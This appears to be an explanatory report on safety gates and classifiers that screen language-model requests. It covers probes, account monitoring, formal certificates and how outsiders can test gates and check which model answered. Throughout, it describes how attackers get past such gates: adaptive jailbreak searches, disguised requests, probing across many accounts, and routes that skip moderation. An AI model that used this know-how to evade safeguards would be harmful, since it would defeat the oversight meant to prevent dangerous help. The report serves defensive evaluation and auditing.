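*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) provides separate evidence for checking answers. It tested nine defences against an automated attacker that kept revising its attempts to make a model reveal secrets. The only one that succeeded was a program that checked each answer before the user received it. It allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. But a program can search for a known secret far more reliably than it can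 recognise dangerous chemistry, so a safety gate is unlikely to do as well.

### Reading the base model's activations

A probe partly makes up for the gate's limited computing power by reusing the base model's computations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion.

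On about 7,000 saved exchanges from earlier attacks, the best probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, almost as few as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did. Because the attacks were fixed in advance, the test does not show how the probe would do against someone trying to fool it.

A second gate helps only if it fails on different requests from the first. The probe was most useful when combined with a text classifier, because their mistakes were less similar than those of two text classifiers. But in Zhang and colleagues' study, a majority vote among the four routers gave almost no protection, because the same strings worked against most of them.

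For exchanges that the probe flags, the final system combines the raw scores of both parts:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives a disguised request a score of 3 and the classifier gives it −1, the final score is 1.2, or about 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probe's high score outweighs the classifier's mildly negative one.

The classifier only checks exchanges that the probe flags, so the developers set the probe to flag many more exchanges than the system blocks. The probe sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the classifier.

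### Attacks on Fable's switch

Public evidence about attacks on switches in products is more limited. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests because its gate recognised the tasks and switched to Opus. This shows that the switch withholds the stronger model's abilities when the gate recognises a task, but an attacker would try to disguise the task.

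SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have broken through Fable's safeguards shortly after launch, and that Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. Such disputes are hard to settle without an agreed definition, and Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating jailbreak severity. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which does not rule out less serious ones.

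### Watching accounts and traffic

A gate that judges each request separately treats an attacker's 600,000th attempt the same as the first, so UK AISI recommends that companies look for suspicious patterns across many requests. UK AISI ran its tests on accounts exempt from bans, and it expects that repeated flags would probably have got a standard account banned. Anthropic and OpenAI have both added defences against UK AISI's method.

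If half of the 660,000 queries had set off the gate, and the company had suspended each account after 100 flags, the attacker would have needed 3,300 accounts. Shafran and colleagues warn that attackers can create many accounts, in the extreme case one for each request. Identity checks make this more expensive, and a company can also search for nearly identical text from different accounts.

Counting flags can also punish honest specialists. If the gate wrongly flags 5% of a biologist's 2,000 requests, the biologist would reach 100 flags too. Many small variations on the same flagged text are better evidence of an attack than the number of flags alone.

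### Charging for blocked requests

Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model has written anything. Its *Refusals and fallback* explains that the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. It applies to requests blocked for biology, the development of frontier language models or attempts to extract the model's reasoning, where the company measures few false alarms.

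Customers pay nothing for cybersecurity requests that the classifiers block at this stage. This means programmers don't pay when the gate blocks them by mistake, but it also makes the cybersecurity boundary cheaper for attackers to probe. Every blocked request still counts toward the customer's rate limit, which slows attackers down.

UK AISI's attack on Constitutional Classifiers cost about $330, or 0.05 cents per query. If half the queries had set off the gate and each of those had cost an extra cent, the attack would have cost $3,300 more. That might discourage a casual attacker, but not a well-funded one. Anthropic gives no figures for how much charging has reduced attacks.

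The API's handling of fallbacks may also limit probing as a side effect. After a conversation switches to a fallback model, later requests that allow a fallback usually go straight to that model for about an hour. Anthropic does this to avoid paying for attempts that the gate would probably block again. During that time, an attacker can learn little more about the gate from the same conversation, but can start a new one.

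Charging also makes honest users pay for false alarms. A developer who wants to copy this practice should first measure the false alarm rate in each category and should refund users when the gate was wrong.

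## What can be proved about a gate

A gate made of a single linear layer that reads 4,096 activations has 4,097 learned numbers, while the model behind it has billions. This makes it attractive to prove the gate correct and leave the large model unproved. Control engineers have done something similar for aircraft and robots for more than twenty years, but their proofs rely on facts about the physical world that have no good equivalent in language. The certificates available for language gates therefore cover much less.

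### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the Simplex architecture, which Crenshaw (2008) summarises as a switch between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two sorting programs. Engineers can prove that a slow program, bubble sort, is correct, but they can't prove it for a faster, more complicated one. They let the fast program rearrange the list through a small verified component that stops it from adding, deleting or changing items. If the fast program finishes on time, a single pass through the list checks that the items are in order. If it is late or wrong, bubble sort sorts the list instead, so the result is correct whatever the fast program does.

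This works because a sorted list is easy to check, unlike an answer in ordinary language. For the specially constructed models in Ball and colleagues' proofs, no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Under a further assumption about watermarking, a filter that can also rewrite prompts fails too.

In a physical system, engineers often can't tell whether a command is right, but they can check whether a backup could still recover afterwards. Suppose a robot's top speed is 2 metres per second, and its backup is a set of brakes that can stop it from that speed within 2 metres. A decision module measures the distance to the nearest wall every tenth of a second, during which the robot can travel 0.2 metres. If the module brakes whenever the distance is below 2.2 metres, the robot can never hit a wall. At 2.2 metres or more, the robot will still have at least 2 metres left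 at the next check, which is enough to stop. The proof doesn't depend on how the controller steers the robot, so the controller can be a neural network that nobody understands.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is complex, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

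### What the proof requires

The safety proof for a robot requires a formal definition of an unsafe state, a model of what happens next, a backup that engineers can trust, and a switch to that backup in time. Language systems don't fully meet any of these requirements.

| Requirement | Robot | Language system |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of unsafe states | The distance to a wall is zero | Written policies and labelled examples, with many disputed cases |
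| Model of what happens next | Equations of motion | No equations for what a user will ask next or do with an answer |
| Trusted backup | Brakes with a known stopping distance | Usually another language model, which has no proof of its own |
| Switch in time | A check every tenth of a second | Possible if the system holds text back until the check is complete |

The first requirement can be hard to meet even for robots. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) used neural controllers to run a pendulum and a small rover. For the pendulum, they could calculate the region from which the backup controller would always recover. For the rover, they set limits on speed and on distance from obstacles, because it is hard to write equations that cover every unsafe situation. A gate's threshold is more like these limits than like a calculated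 recovery region.

For a language model, a fixed refusal message is a simple way to meet the third requirement. It contains no dangerous information, so nobody needs to verify a second model. Plain blocking is therefore closer to the Simplex design than switching to Opus 4.8 is. But a refusal isn't always a safe backup, since it could leave a person in acute distress worse off. Refusing everything would also be useless. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) make the same point in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* about a car that always uses its safety controller. The hard part is letting the complex controller do as much as possible without losing the guarantee.

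Sha also requires that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the backup. Claude Fable's switch partway through an answer doesn't meet this requirement, because Opus builds on whatever Fable has already written.

### Checking the backup's plans

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need to prove the backup controller correct in advance. The decision module instead checks each plan while the system is running:

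1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller extends the command into a full plan. For a car, this could be to make the proposed move, then steer to the side of the road and stop.
3. The decision module works out every state that the plan could lead to.
4. If all of those states are safe, the module stores the plan and carries out its first command. Otherwise it carries out the next command in the last plan that passed.

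The proof goes one step at a time. The system starts with a safe plan, and at each step it either continues that plan or replaces it with one that has passed the check. It therefore always has a safe plan, even if both controllers propose bad ones. In a simulation of 15 F-16 aircraft crossing a circle, two collided when neural networks flew them without this protection, but all stayed at least 1,500 feet apart with it.

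A language system could copy this design by holding back each complete answer until a check approves it, with a fixed refusal as the stored plan. The developer would not have to trust the fallback model, because the check would cover its answers too. But Mehmood and colleagues' proof assumes that the decision module is correct and has an accurate model of the system. In a language system, that module would be a learned classifier, so the proof would assume what the developer wanted to prove, which is that the classifier decides correctly.

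The design is more promising for AI agents whose rules a program can check, such as a coding agent that may write only to one folder. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend applying formal proofs to parts like these and leaving the large model outside the trusted core. *GURU* (2026) describes an engineering system in which learned agents make proposals, a rules engine decides, and a validated solver or algorithm serves as the trusted backup. The guarantee depends on having such trusted parts. *ADMITBench* (2026), a test of language models that give industrial advice, also separates the model that proposes from the evaluator that decides, but explicitly disclaims the formal guarantees of Simplex.

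### Retries and identical requests

A gate's error rate for single answers can understate the risk if the system retries. Suppose a gate wrongly approves 5% of harmful answers, and the developer's software keeps generating answers until one passes. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* that, if the errors are independent, the chance of approving at least one harmful answer is 40% after 10 attempts and 92% after 50. If the gate makes the same decision every time, retrying adds no risk.

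Wan and colleagues prove that a guarantee holds for every possible source of proposals only if it covers the whole set of approved actions at once. A robot's gate can meet this condition by working out which movements are safe before the controller proposes one. A language gate would have to do the same for all possible answers, which is far harder.

They also prove a limit for situations that look alike to the gate but need different decisions:

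risk + lost usefulness + distinguishability ≥ 1

Here risk is the chance of approving something unsafe, and lost usefulness is the chance of withholding something safe. Distinguishability runs from 0, when the gate receives identical information in safe and unsafe cases, to 1, when it can always tell them apart.

In OpenAI's example, someone asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code. If a security engineer and a burglar send the same message, distinguishability is 0. However it is trained, a gate that lets the engineer through 95% of the time must also let the burglar through 95% of the time, so the risk is 0.95 and the lost usefulness is 0.05. If identity checks and account history raised distinguishability to 0.3, the two kinds of error could add up to as little as 0.7. This gives a mathematical reason for access programmes that verify who is asking.

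### A certificate for the final layer

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, avoid having to define harm by using examples of it. Their May 2026 paper examines three guard classifiers for toxic language, which the team built from Llama-3.1-8B and two much smaller models, BERT and GPT-2. The method has four steps:

1. Run known harmful prompts through the classifier and record the activations that enter its final layer.
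2. Draw a box around those activations by noting the lowest and highest value of each one.
3. Calculate the lowest score that the final layer could give to any point in the box.
4. If that score is above the threshold, the classifier provably fires on every point in the box.

The third step is easy because the final layer works like a linear probe, with a weight w for each activation and a constant b (the bias). It converts z, the weighted sum plus b, to a score:

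score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A higher z always gives a higher score, so the lowest score comes from the lowest z. Each activation can vary within the box independently of the others. If its weight is positive, the worst case is its lowest value, l. If its weight is negative, the worst case is its highest value, u. The lowest possible sum is therefore

z_min = the sum of min(w × l, w × u) over all activations + b

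This is the exact value at one corner of the box. Computing it takes one pass through the weights, even for a large model.

Suppose a classifier has only two activations, with weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5. Among the known harmful prompts, the first activation runs from 1 to 2 and the second from 0 to 1.2. The lowest score in the box formed by these ranges is at the corner (1, 1.2), where z is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the score is about 0.57. With a threshold of 0.5, the box passes and the classifier is certain to fire on every point in it, but with a threshold of 0.6 the box fails because the score at that corner is too low.

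The failure at 0.6 comes from a small region in one corner, about 0.2% of the box. There may be no real prompt in that region, but an exact certificate has to hold at every point in the box.

Empty corners are a much bigger problem with thousands of activations. Suppose each of 4,096 activations can move z up or down by at most 0.01. If they vary independently and evenly, z typically moves by less than 0.4, because most of the changes cancel out. In the worst corner, all 4,096 changes lower z, by about 41 in total. Kezins and colleagues reduce the empty space by rotating the box to line up with the data, which doesn't change any scores. They also try grouping similar prompts and drawing a smaller box around each group.

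### A certificate with probabilities

In the second version, Kezins and colleagues replace the boxes with one or more multidimensional bell curves fitted to the activations of the harmful prompts. The final layer only multiplies and adds to compute z, before converting it to a score, so each curve produces a one-dimensional bell curve of z values. The certified coverage is the share of that curve above the threshold, or a weighted average of the shares if there are several curves.

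In the two-activation example, let the first activation have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and the second a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If they are independent, the mean of z is 2 × 1.5 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 1.9. Its variance is 2² × 0.25² + 0.3² = 0.34, so its standard deviation is about 0.58. A threshold of 0.6 corresponds to a z of 0.41, which is about 2.6 standard deviations below the mean, so the coverage is about 99.5%, although the box failed at the same threshold.

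The two certificates also protect differently against an attacker. Rewording a prompt many times can't defeat an exact certificate as long as the activations stay inside the box. A coverage of 90% means that a random draw from the bell curve has a 90% chance of being covered. An attacker who made ten independent draws would have a 65% chance of at least one miss, and a real attacker would search for misses deliberately.

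### Why every classifier failed

None of the three classifiers received an exact certificate, with one box or with several. The paper labels these results "SAT", which means that a counterexample exists, not that the classifier passed. The table also shows each classifier's results on 100 harmful prompts from outside the training data, and its lowest score on the 10,000 known harmful prompts used for the final boxes.

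| Classifier | Threshold | Harmful test prompts caught | Lowest score on a known harmful prompt | Exact certificate | Probabilistic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85% | 0.002 | No | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100% | 0.003 | No | 80% |
| BERT | 0.48 | 86% | 0.070 | No | 55% |

Llama caught all 100 test prompts but scored at least one of the 10,000 known harmful prompts at 0.003. A single box around all 10,000 must contain that prompt, so the lowest score in the box is at most 0.003, and the box had to fail at a threshold of 0.80.

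The perfect test result is also weaker evidence than it looks. With no misses among 100 random prompts, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 300 of the 10,000. And the team chose the thresholds using the same test prompts. One of its two rules for choosing a threshold picks the lowest score of any harmful prompt in the test, which guarantees a perfect result on them. For Llama, both rules gave a threshold of 0.80.

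Kezins and colleagues argue that the low-scoring prompts prove the failures are real and not just caused by empty corners. They are right about the single boxes, but there the certificate adds little, because anyone could have found the same misses by running the 10,000 prompts through the classifier and sorting the scores. The smaller boxes are harder to interpret. The grouping method can leave unusual prompts outside every box, so some of those boxes may have failed only because of empty corners.

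The calculation would be more informative for a classifier that already caught every known example. A pass would then show that there are no misses in the space between the examples, which testing could not show. The developer would first have to fix the known misses and check the labels, because a single harmless prompt mislabeled as harmful makes a box fail when the classifier correctly gives it a low score.

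Probabilistic coverage isn't a reliable estimate of the catch rate either. If the 100 test prompts were a random sample, a threshold set at their lowest score should miss about 1% of similar prompts, but the bell curves for Llama imply that it would miss 20%. BERT caught 86% of the test prompts, though its coverage was only 55%. The curves evidently fit the activations badly. For Llama, the team had to ignore correlations between activations because 10,000 prompts were too few to estimate them.

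Lowering a classifier's threshold raises its coverage but can make it flag too many harmless prompts to be useful. With a threshold of 0.13, BERT's coverage rose from 55% to 100%, but its precision on the test set implies that it flagged 59 of the 100 harmless prompts, up from 6. With a threshold of 0.15, GPT-2's coverage rose to 98%, and it flagged 83 of the 100 harmless prompts. Neither change produced an exact certificate.

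### Beyond the examples and the final layer

Even a box that passed would cover only the kinds of harm in the examples. Kezins and colleagues used toxic statements about groups of people, so their boxes don't cover weapons or self-harm. The boxes also generalised poorly even within that subject. When the team drew a single box for Llama around 9,900 harmful prompts, it contained only 23 of the other 100, so a certificate for that box would have left out most new toxic prompts.

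A larger box would contain more harmful prompts but also more harmless ones. GPT-2's single box contained 83% of the held-out harmful prompts, but only 56% of the prompts in it were harmful. A certificate for that box would also have proved that the classifier wrongly flags every harmless prompt inside it.

The proof covers only the final layer, not the earlier layers that turn the text into activations. An attacker who disguises a request may move its activations out of the box, where the certificate doesn't apply. The developer also can't turn a failing corner back into text, so the method can't supply new training examples.

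A certificate also applies to only one version of the model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on later models derived from the original. The probes ranked requests about as well as before, even though the direction that separates harmful from harmless activations had rotated by up to 35 degrees. Such a rotation changes the scores at the corners of a box, so a developer has to redraw and recheck the boxes after every update. This takes little computing power, so the method is practical as a routine test.

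### Certificates for small changes in wording

Other researchers certify against changes to the text itself, guaranteeing that a system's decision will stay the same if an attacker alters no more than a certain number of tokens in a prompt. The usual method, randomised smoothing, runs the system on many randomly altered copies of the prompt and takes the most common decision.

Suppose each copy keeps a random 10 of a prompt's 100 tokens and hides the rest. If an attacker changes two tokens, about 81% of the copies contain neither of them, so at most 19% of the votes can change. If 75% of the copies originally voted "harmful", at least 56% still will, and the decision stays the same. With three changed tokens, up to 27% of the votes could change, which is enough to overturn the majority, so the certificate covers only two changes.

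Published results are similar in size. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certified a safety detector based on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 token changes anywhere in the prompt, or an average of about 6.5 if the changes were confined to a block at the end. Even these guarantees hold only if the detector's judgements are consistent with those of an ideal judge of harm, which is part of what a developer would like to prove.

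Some certificates also make unrealistic assumptions about attacks. SmoothLLM, an early method, assumes that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that the success rate falls gradually as more characters change, and replaced the fixed cut-off with a probability.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, trained Llama 3 to cope with damaged prompts. Their defence cut the success rate of automated gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. They measured this reduction but did not prove it, since their proof covers only changes within a fixed number of tokens. An attacker who rewords the whole request changes nearly every token, which exceeds any of these limits.

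### Limits that hold for every prompt

A system with two models can have a guarantee that holds however the attacker words the prompt. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, pair a capable model with a small guide model trained only on the permitted subject. The capable model writes an answer, and the system sends it only if

P_capable ≤ 2^(kN) × P_guide

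Here P_capable and P_guide are the probabilities that the two models give the whole answer, N is its length in tokens, and k sets the strictness. If the answer fails, the system can try again up to T times before it declines. The chance of sending any particular answer is therefore at most T × 2^(kN) × P_guide. The guide never receives the user's prompt, so no wording of the prompt can raise this limit.

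For an off-topic 20-token answer, with k at 5 and one attempt, the limit is 2^100 × 10^−40, or about 1 in 8 billion, if the guide gives each token a probability of 0.01. If the answer is on-topic and each token gets 0.1, the formula gives a number far above 1, so it sets no real limit.

Emde and colleagues tested the method on medical questions, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a 184-million-parameter guide. Without the gate, the system scored 73.4% on PubMedQA, a medical test. When they limited the probability of each off-topic answer in a test collection to 1 in 100,000, the score fell to 66.7%. At 1 in 10 billion, it fell to 47.7% because the gate rejected many correct medical answers.

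The limit applies to each exact answer, not to all bad answers together. If an off-topic reply could be worded in a billion ways, each limited to a probability of 1 in 10 billion, the total could be as high as 10%. Emde and colleagues acknowledge they can't calculate this total.

The certificate also covers only the subject of an answer, not whether it is harmful. The guide doesn't take the question as input, so "Once a year" counts as a good reply from a tax adviser even if the user asked how often to shower. A small guide may fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so a medical system could pass this check and still recommend a dangerous dose.

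*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proves a limit on harm without defining harm. In the simplest case, the system picks one of two models at random to write an answer. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the smaller of the two models' probabilities for that answer, divided by their average. If the base model gives an answer 0.10 and the safety expert gives it 0.001, the system accepts it about 2% of the time. If both give it 0.10, the system always accepts it. After R rejected answers, the system declines to answer.

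The chance of a harmful answer is then at most R times that of the safer model, whichever of the two that is. If R is 10 and the safer model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, the limit is once in 1,000.

The method needs the two models to give similar probabilities to the same complete answers. To calculate their overlap, take the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each possible answer and add these up. With ten attempts, the system declines 11% of requests if the overlap is 0.2 and 90% if it is 0.01. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little. They ran their experiments on synthetic data and image generation. They expect the method to work better against a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in one model, than against jailbreaks, which often work on many models.

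## How outsiders can test a gate

Formal certificates cover only a small part of what a language gate does, so outside reviewers rely mostly on tests and records. They need to check whether the gate judges requests correctly, whether it ran on a particular request, and which model wrote the answer.

A single reply may not show which model wrote it or why. Suppose a tester asks Claude Fable about a toxin and gets a careful, harmless answer. Opus may have written it after a switch. Fable may also have written it, either because the gate classified the question as harmless or because the request reached Fable by a route the gate does not cover.

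### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a gate misses a share p of harmful requests, and a tester sends it n of them, picked at random. The chance that the gate catches them all is

(1 − p)^n

If the miss rate p is 6% and the number of trials n is 50, the chance of seeing no misses is 0.94^50, or about 4.5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, a clean run of 50 rules out miss rates above 5.8% but not lower ones. The highest plausible rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials.

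| Trials | Highest plausible miss rate with no misses | With one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

Testers need about 3,000 trials without a miss to support a claim that a gate's miss rate is below 0.1%. The rule for setting a threshold from a risk budget needed only 999 because it limits the average miss rate over many possible calibration sets. After 999 trials without a miss, testers can be only 63% confident that this particular gate's miss rate is below 0.1%.

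A test that allows no misses also fails many good gates. A gate with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a miss. A tester who allows one miss needs about 4,700 trials to support the same claim.

Many published attack results are based on few prompts. In the 50-prompt tests by Shen and colleagues, the PAIR attack succeeded against NGSD on Vicuna three times, or 6%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 17%. The attack succeeded against SSD 14 times, which gives a range of 16% to 42%. The experiment is good evidence that NGSD resists this attack better than SSD does, but not that only 6% of attacks get through. Where the results table shows 0%, the true rate could be almost 6%.

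A percentage is hard to use without the number of cases tested. Anthropic reported blocking Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but did not report how many cases it tested. About 300 trials without a failure would support that figure for the wordings tested.

The trials also have to be independent. If a tester writes 60 paraphrases of each of 50 requests, the 3,000 results are mostly repeated measurements of how the gate handles the same 50 ideas. To make a claim about each of ten languages, a tester needs 3,000 trials in each language.

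### Searching for the exceptions

The arithmetic applies only to requests drawn at random. An attacker who has found the one wording in 1,000 that a gate misses may succeed with it every time.

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, attacked three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests. One method put each request to Fable 5 in six fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play, and 17 of the 46,956 attempts succeeded (0.04%). In another method, an attacking model revised its prompts according to Fable's replies, and it succeeded on 393 of the 7,826 requests (5%). A tester who had used only the fixed disguises could have claimed a success rate below 0.1% with high confidence, but the claim would have applied only to those disguises.

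Adaptive red-teaming, in which testers respond to each failure, estimates how much effort an attacker needs rather than a miss rate. Constitutional Classifiers++ reports the number of attempts behind each serious break, which is more useful than a percentage for judging that effort.

When a search for jailbreaks finds nothing, how informative that result is depends on who did the searching. Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards* reports that more than 1,000 hours of outside testing produced no universal jailbreak (a single method that works on a wide range of harmful requests) for Fable 5. It also reports that UK AISI made progress towards one in its first testing period.

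Results for one version may not hold for the next. Franco also tried an attack that rewords a request persuasively, once, with no feedback. It succeeded on 0.4% of requests to Fable 5 and 7.6% of requests to Fable 5.1. The second test used a newer attacking model, which may explain part of the increase, but an operator who had relied on the Fable 5 result would have had no warning of it.

### Who labels the answers

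A test needs a judge, human or model, to decide which requests were harmful and which answers were dangerous. If the judge makes the same mistakes as the gate, the test will not reveal them. Suppose a gate misses 10 of 100 harmful requests, and the model that labels the test set wrongly calls eight of those ten harmless. The test set then contains 92 requests labelled harmful, of which the gate missed two. The reported miss rate is 2.2%, when the true rate is 10%.

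This can easily happen when a developer uses related models to write the answers and to judge them. Shen and colleagues, for example, used Qwen-max to judge answers from several models, including Qwen3. A judge from another model family would have been a better check, though this doesn't show that the judgements were wrong.

Franco used five judges from five companies and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of them classified the answer as harmful. The judges disagreed widely. Of 6,840 answers that the attack software had flagged as successes, GPT-6 Astra Pro classified 66.5% as harmful and Gemini 3.8 Flash 20.0%. The rule for combining votes also changed the ranking. Opus 4.8 was the easiest model to break when one vote was enough (10.4%, against 9.9% for Fable 5.1), but Fable 5.1 was the easiest when four were required (8.2%, against 5.8% for Opus 4.8).

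Using several companies' models reduces the risk of a shared blind spot but doesn't remove it. If each of five judges independently overlooks 10% of harmful answers, all five will overlook the same one about once in 100,000. If they learned from similar text and have the same gap, all five could overlook one in ten. The panel examined only the answers that the attack software had flagged, so it could remove false successes but not recover those the software had missed.

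People should label a random sample without seeing the gate's scores, and the sample should include cases where the models agreed. They also need to read each answer in full. In a small sample of successful attacks on Fable 5.1, Franco found that about a fifth of the answers opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing and then supplied the harmful content.

The labellers also need a written policy. Anthropic has published categories for Fable 5's cybersecurity gate, and one of them covers work such as penetration testing, where security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic accepts that this work is often legitimate but expected to block it on Fable 5 until the company could better limit access to known users. If the gate blocks a legitimate penetration test, a labeller judging harm would record a false alarm, but a labeller applying the policy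 would record a correct decision. A reviewer needs both labels, the first to measure how much the gate hinders legitimate users and the second to measure whether it follows its rules.

### Did the gate run on this request?

In Franco's tests, Fable 5 returned an empty response to 44% of the attempts that all three models faced. An empty response counts as a failed attack, but the success rate doesn't show whether the gate or the model stopped the attack. The records that accompany each response can help outsiders tell which one did.

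According to the Claude developer guide by Bricken and colleagues, the stop reason is "refusal" whether a classifier blocked the request or the model itself refused it. Developers can usually tell the two cases apart by the classifier's category, but it can be missing.

When a fallback model answers, the response includes its name, and a usage record lists every model tried. In the guide's example, the record lists Fable with 408 input tokens and no output, then Opus 4.8 with 412 input tokens and 264 output tokens. This shows that the gate fired before Fable wrote anything. The usage record is the most dependable of these signals. A separate marker shows where a switch occurred, but it is missing when an earlier switch has already moved the conversation to Opus.

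These records are the company's own account, and they show much less when the gate doesn't flag a request. The response can be the same whether a request passed the gate or never reached it. An outsider can test for this only indirectly, by taking harmless requests that the gate is known to flag and sending each one through the app, the API, file uploads and cloud resellers. If a request gets an ordinary answer from the base model on only one of these routes, the gate may not be running there.

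According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI found product configurations in which harmful content could enter or leave the system without triggering moderation, and OpenAI then changed those configurations. The fault was in the connections around the classifier, so retraining the classifier would not have helped.

Results from one account may not hold for others, because OpenAI makes GPT-6 Astra stricter for higher-risk accounts. A tester whose account has been flagged may see a more cautious system than a new customer does. Testers should use several accounts and record each account's history.

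### Statistical tests of which model answered

A tester who doubts the company's label can compare the answers with known samples from the named model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only text. It counts how many tokens match, position by position, in pairs of answers to the same prompt, and then calculates

difference = average matches within the reference answers + average matches within the API's answers − 2 × average matches between the two sets

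Suppose two reference answers share 12 tokens on average, two API answers also share 12, and a reference answer shares 9 with an API answer. The difference is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the same model had written both sets, the difference would be close to 0. To find out whether 6 could arise by chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and count how often the difference is still at least 6.

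With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected a typical compressed or watermarked version of a model 77% of the time. It detected replacement with a different model more easily, except when both models were from the Llama family. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 each. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The test wrongly flags 5% of honest services, so chance alone would account for one or two flags.

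A gate is harder to audit this way because it switches only some requests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran the same kind of test on a service that secretly mixes two versions of a model. When 20% of the answers came from a compressed version, the test flagged the service no more often than it would have flagged an honest one. A tester should therefore focus on subjects that the gate is likely to flag, because most of those answers will come from the second model.

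*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), a paper about services that resell access to models, deals with this problem by testing each prompt separately and combining the results with a formula that gives great weight to a few strong signals. If nine prompts each give a p-value of 0.5, which is no evidence of a switch, and a tenth gives 0.001, the combined p-value is about 0.01. A simple average would be 0.45 and would hide the switch.

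A dishonest service could also recognise test prompts and send only those to the advertised model. *API-TAIL* (2026) makes this harder by using natural prompts and collecting one answer to each. The tester calculates how likely each answer would be if the advertised model had written it, and counts those that are too unlikely. The method allows for ordinary differences in temperature (the randomness setting) and in the software that runs the model, since these can change the output even when the weights are the same.

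Cai and colleagues found simpler methods unreliable. Asking a model for its name reveals at most its model family, and a hidden instruction can change the answer. Token probabilities are a much stronger signal, but the tester needs a copy of the model for comparison and an API that returns the probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI's API returned the top 20 for each token, and Anthropic's returned none.

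Outsiders can't compare the weights of closed models such as Fable and Opus. The best available reference is a set of answers from Opus when the user selects it directly. A match would show that the company serves the same model whether the gate or the user selects Opus, but not that this model is the one the company described. Token-level and internal gates change the output without replacing the base model, so a positive test would not show whether the gate had replaced the model or only changed its output.

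### Attestation and cryptographic proof

Hardware attestation gives stronger evidence. A protected area of the processor measures the software and weights loaded into it and signs the result with a key that the chip's manufacturer controls. The user compares the measurement with a published one. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on one Nvidia H100 with and without this protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected model produced 3% fewer tokens per second and took 16% longer to begin each answer.

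Attestation replaces trust in the AI company with trust in the chip's manufacturer, and it only works if the company offers it. For a gate, the measurement would have to cover the classifier, the threshold, the switching code and both models. A measurement of Fable's weights alone would show that Fable was loaded, but not that the gate had checked the request first. To keep its weights secret, a company could let a trusted auditor test one exact version and publish that version's measurement.

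A zero-knowledge proof uses cryptography to show that a particular model carried out a calculation, without revealing the model's weights. Cai and colleagues note that this takes substantial extra computation for large language models. Proving only a small gate would take less, and that might be enough if the gate is a separate text classifier. But a probe reads activations from the base model, so a proof that covered only the probe would not show that those activations were genuine.

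| Evidence | What it can show | Cost or requirement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label on the answer | Which model the company names | None | Depends on the company's honesty |
| Refusal code and usage record | That something blocked the request, and which models tried | Logging every response | Same, and a quiet gate leaves little trace |
| Statistical test | That the answers differ from a reference model's | A few hundred answers from each; under $1 in 2024 | Weak when few requests switch |
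| Token probabilities | Small changes to a model | A copy of the model, and access to the probabilities | Companies can withhold them |
| Hardware attestation | Which software and weights the processor loaded | Suitable chips and a modest loss of speed | The company must offer it |
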